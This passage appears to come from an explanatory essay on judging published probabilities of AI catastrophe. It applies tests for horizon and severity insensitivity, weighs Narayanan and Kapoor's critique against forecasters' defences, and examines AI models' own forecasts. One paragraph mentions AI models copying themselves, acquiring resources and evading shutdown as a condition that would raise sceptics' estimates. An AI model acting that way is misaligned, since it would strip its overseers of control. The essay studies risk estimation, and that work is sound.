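The researcher knows much less about any one of those readers with flat answers. The chance that the account caused that reader's flat answers is somewhere between 25% and 92%. It is 25% if the account changed only the 15%, who are a quarter of the 60% with flat answers. It is 92% if the account flattened the answers of all the 55% who would otherwise have given varied ones and made nearly everyone else's answers vary, because it then caused the flatness in 55 of every 60 cases.

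The 77% from the banana test has a similar limit, since it applies when the researcher knows nothing about a person except her answers. Readers usually know more about a named scientist, such as her published arguments or what she says the number is for. Hinton's remark that he uses his figure to convey seriousness is better evidence about that figure than any ratio would be.

### Flat answers at the low end

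Answering 0% to all four questions is as flat a response as answering 20% to all four, and feeling could be responsible for either. Dread could raise estimates, and fondness for technology or contempt for people who worry about robots could lower them. The affect heuristic predicts both effects, so the test should apply to dismissive estimates as well as alarmed ones.

The same test may give weaker evidence at the low end, where rounding hides the most variation. If nine in ten people with very low estimates would type 0 twice whether or not they relied on affect, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the zeros are not evidence either way.

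Low estimates can still vary with the time horizon. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration saw little risk this century but much more over the next thousand years. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says their estimate for this century would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator such as METR concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. They thought such a finding very unlikely, but it is hard to dismiss an estimate as distaste for the subject when specific evidence would raise it tenfold.

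Narayanan and Kapoor defend looking only for reasons why estimates might be too high. They argue that advocates use high estimates to justify policies that restrict freedom, so those advocates bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable view about who must justify a law, but it gives no reason to look for affect only in worried people's estimates, because a government that decides to leave AI companies alone is also relying on an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving an estimate themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, they replied that this was about a thousand times higher than they would accept under that label. That implies a techno-optimist's estimate should be around 0.015%, which is no better supported than Khan's.

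### Judging a published estimate

A reader who sees an estimate in the news can't run an experiment on the person who gave it, but can still work through the main steps of the test.

1. **Check the wording.** Find the original statement and note the event, the period and any condition attached. Note also whether the figure is an estimate or a limit. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a lower limit, whereas Elon Musk, according to Axios, has put the risk "as high as 20%". Someone who says "more than 10%" for both a decade and a century could mean 11% and 60%.
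2. **Compute the expected ratios.** Use what the speaker has said about when powerful AI will arrive. If she has said nothing, use a range. With a 30% to 80% chance of arrival within ten years and 95% within a century, the horizon ratio should be between about 0.3 and 0.85.
3. **Ask for the conditional probabilities.** If the speaker isn't available, look for published ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress. An overall estimate should lie between such figures, and the panel's does for all three dates.
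4. **Look for control items.** See whether the same person or group has estimated a duller risk in the same form, and work out what the ratio for that risk ought to be. In the 2022 tournament the superforecasters' severity ratio for AI was 0.18, about ten times their ratio for nuclear weapons. This isn't a sign of dread, because a nuclear war has no way of pursuing the survivors and a hostile AI might.
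5. **State a graded conclusion.** The table gives a suitable one for each finding.

| Finding | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| There is one figure, or several for events that can't be compared | The estimate can't be tested for insensitivity |
| The figures vary about as much as the speaker's beliefs imply | No sign of insensitivity, though affect may have moved all of them |
| The figures are flat and the speaker's beliefs are unknown, or would justify it | Little or no evidence of affect |
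| The figures are flat and conflict with the speaker's beliefs | At least one figure or belief is wrong, for an unknown reason |
| The same, but the control items vary as they should | Affect is distinctly more likely than before, though the speaker may be signalling |
| A narrower event has a higher probability than a wider one | At least one figure is wrong, and misreading or affect may explain it |

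Hubinger's estimate falls in the first row. He gave one lower limit for one event over one period, so a critic can object that he offered no method but can't call the estimate insensitive to severity or time horizon.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of forecasts by AI models allows more of the steps, because it covers several horizons and includes a comparison. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast of four models for an AI catastrophe was 0.01% within twelve months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. At a constant rate, the 2030 figure would imply about 0.11% for the first year, so the models put most of the near-term risk in the later years. For a catastrophe from any cause, they gave 1.1% by 2030 and 19% by 2100, a horizon ratio of 0.06, compared with 0.04 for AI. These forecasts belong in the second row.

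That result is weak evidence about whether the four models are right, since their estimates for 2050 differed fivefold, from 1.5% to 7.5%. The conditional step is also less reliable with AI forecasters. Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

### Whether such estimates should guide policy

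Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept an estimate as a basis for policy even if it passed every step. They see three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. She can extrapolate from similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can calculate from a theory, but no adequate theory exists for AI. Astronomers have one for asteroids, because they can infer how often large impacts happen from thousands of observed small ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how much dust would ruin agriculture. Or she can ask the sceptic to trust her judgment, but that requires a track record, which nobody can have for extinction.

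They think the weakness matters because the conclusions are so sensitive to the number. In a cost-benefit analysis, a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people counts as 80 million deaths and a 0.01% chance as 800,000, and a government might halt AI development for the first but not the second. They hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They object only to using the estimates to justify policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* they say they don't expect safety advocates to stop giving probabilities, and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They also favour forecasts of nearer-term developments, such as AI's effect on jobs, where forecasters can build a track record.

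Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whichever view of AI turns out to be right. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. But they acknowledge that some choices can't satisfy both sides. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power if none ever comes. Making powerful AI widely available helps defenders against ordinary misuse, but it might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautiously promoting wide availability for now. A government that follows this advice has in effect judged, at least for the present, that a superintelligence being harder to control is the smaller danger.

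A reader made much the same point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, asking how, if nobody can estimate the risk, they can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it.

Karger defends forecasting on the grounds that officials who debate AI risk already assume it is large enough to matter but rarely state how large they think it is. He argues that published probabilities let someone say that she is more or less worried than the experts and explain what they missed. He compares them to the surveys of inflation expectations that economists have run since the 1960s. He concedes that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities well, and that officials find it easier to rely on an analyst who explains the mechanism than on an unexplained number from a crowd.

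*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 post by someone who spent about a year as the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, calls forecasting a solution in search of a problem. Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute's work has informed AI companies' safety policies and US national security officials. He can't publish most of the details, so outsiders have to trust him on much of this, though he has an interest in the answer. He admits that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In his experience, the most helpful forecasts for decision-makers estimate the effects of a particular policy, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of cyberattacks.

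A single p(doom) doesn't provide that, and even an accurate one may be beside the point. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

Critics can use evidence of insensitivity to show that a particular number carries less information than its wording suggests. If a person would say 10% for any horizon, an official learns nothing about the decade from "10% within a decade". This evidence does not support the claim that all such numbers are made up in the same way, because the tournament and panel forecasts do vary with severity and horizon. Defenders of forecasting can point out that only a stated probability can fail the test. A person who calls the risk "serious" for both ten years and a century may be just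 as insensitive, but we can't check this from her answers. Even so, forecasters can give coherent numbers without having the track record that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, and an official still has no way to know whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth.

How much a flat pair of estimates matters depends on the decision. Incident reporting is worth having whether the danger comes in 2030 or 2090, so an official considering it can ignore the flatness. If she has to choose between halting AI development now and funding twenty years of safety research, she needs to know how the risk is spread over time. Taken literally, an answer of 10% for both the next decade and the next century means that all the risk falls in the first ten years, so the research would come too late to help. Before relying on that answer, the official should ask whether the respondent really believes there is no risk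 after the first decade.
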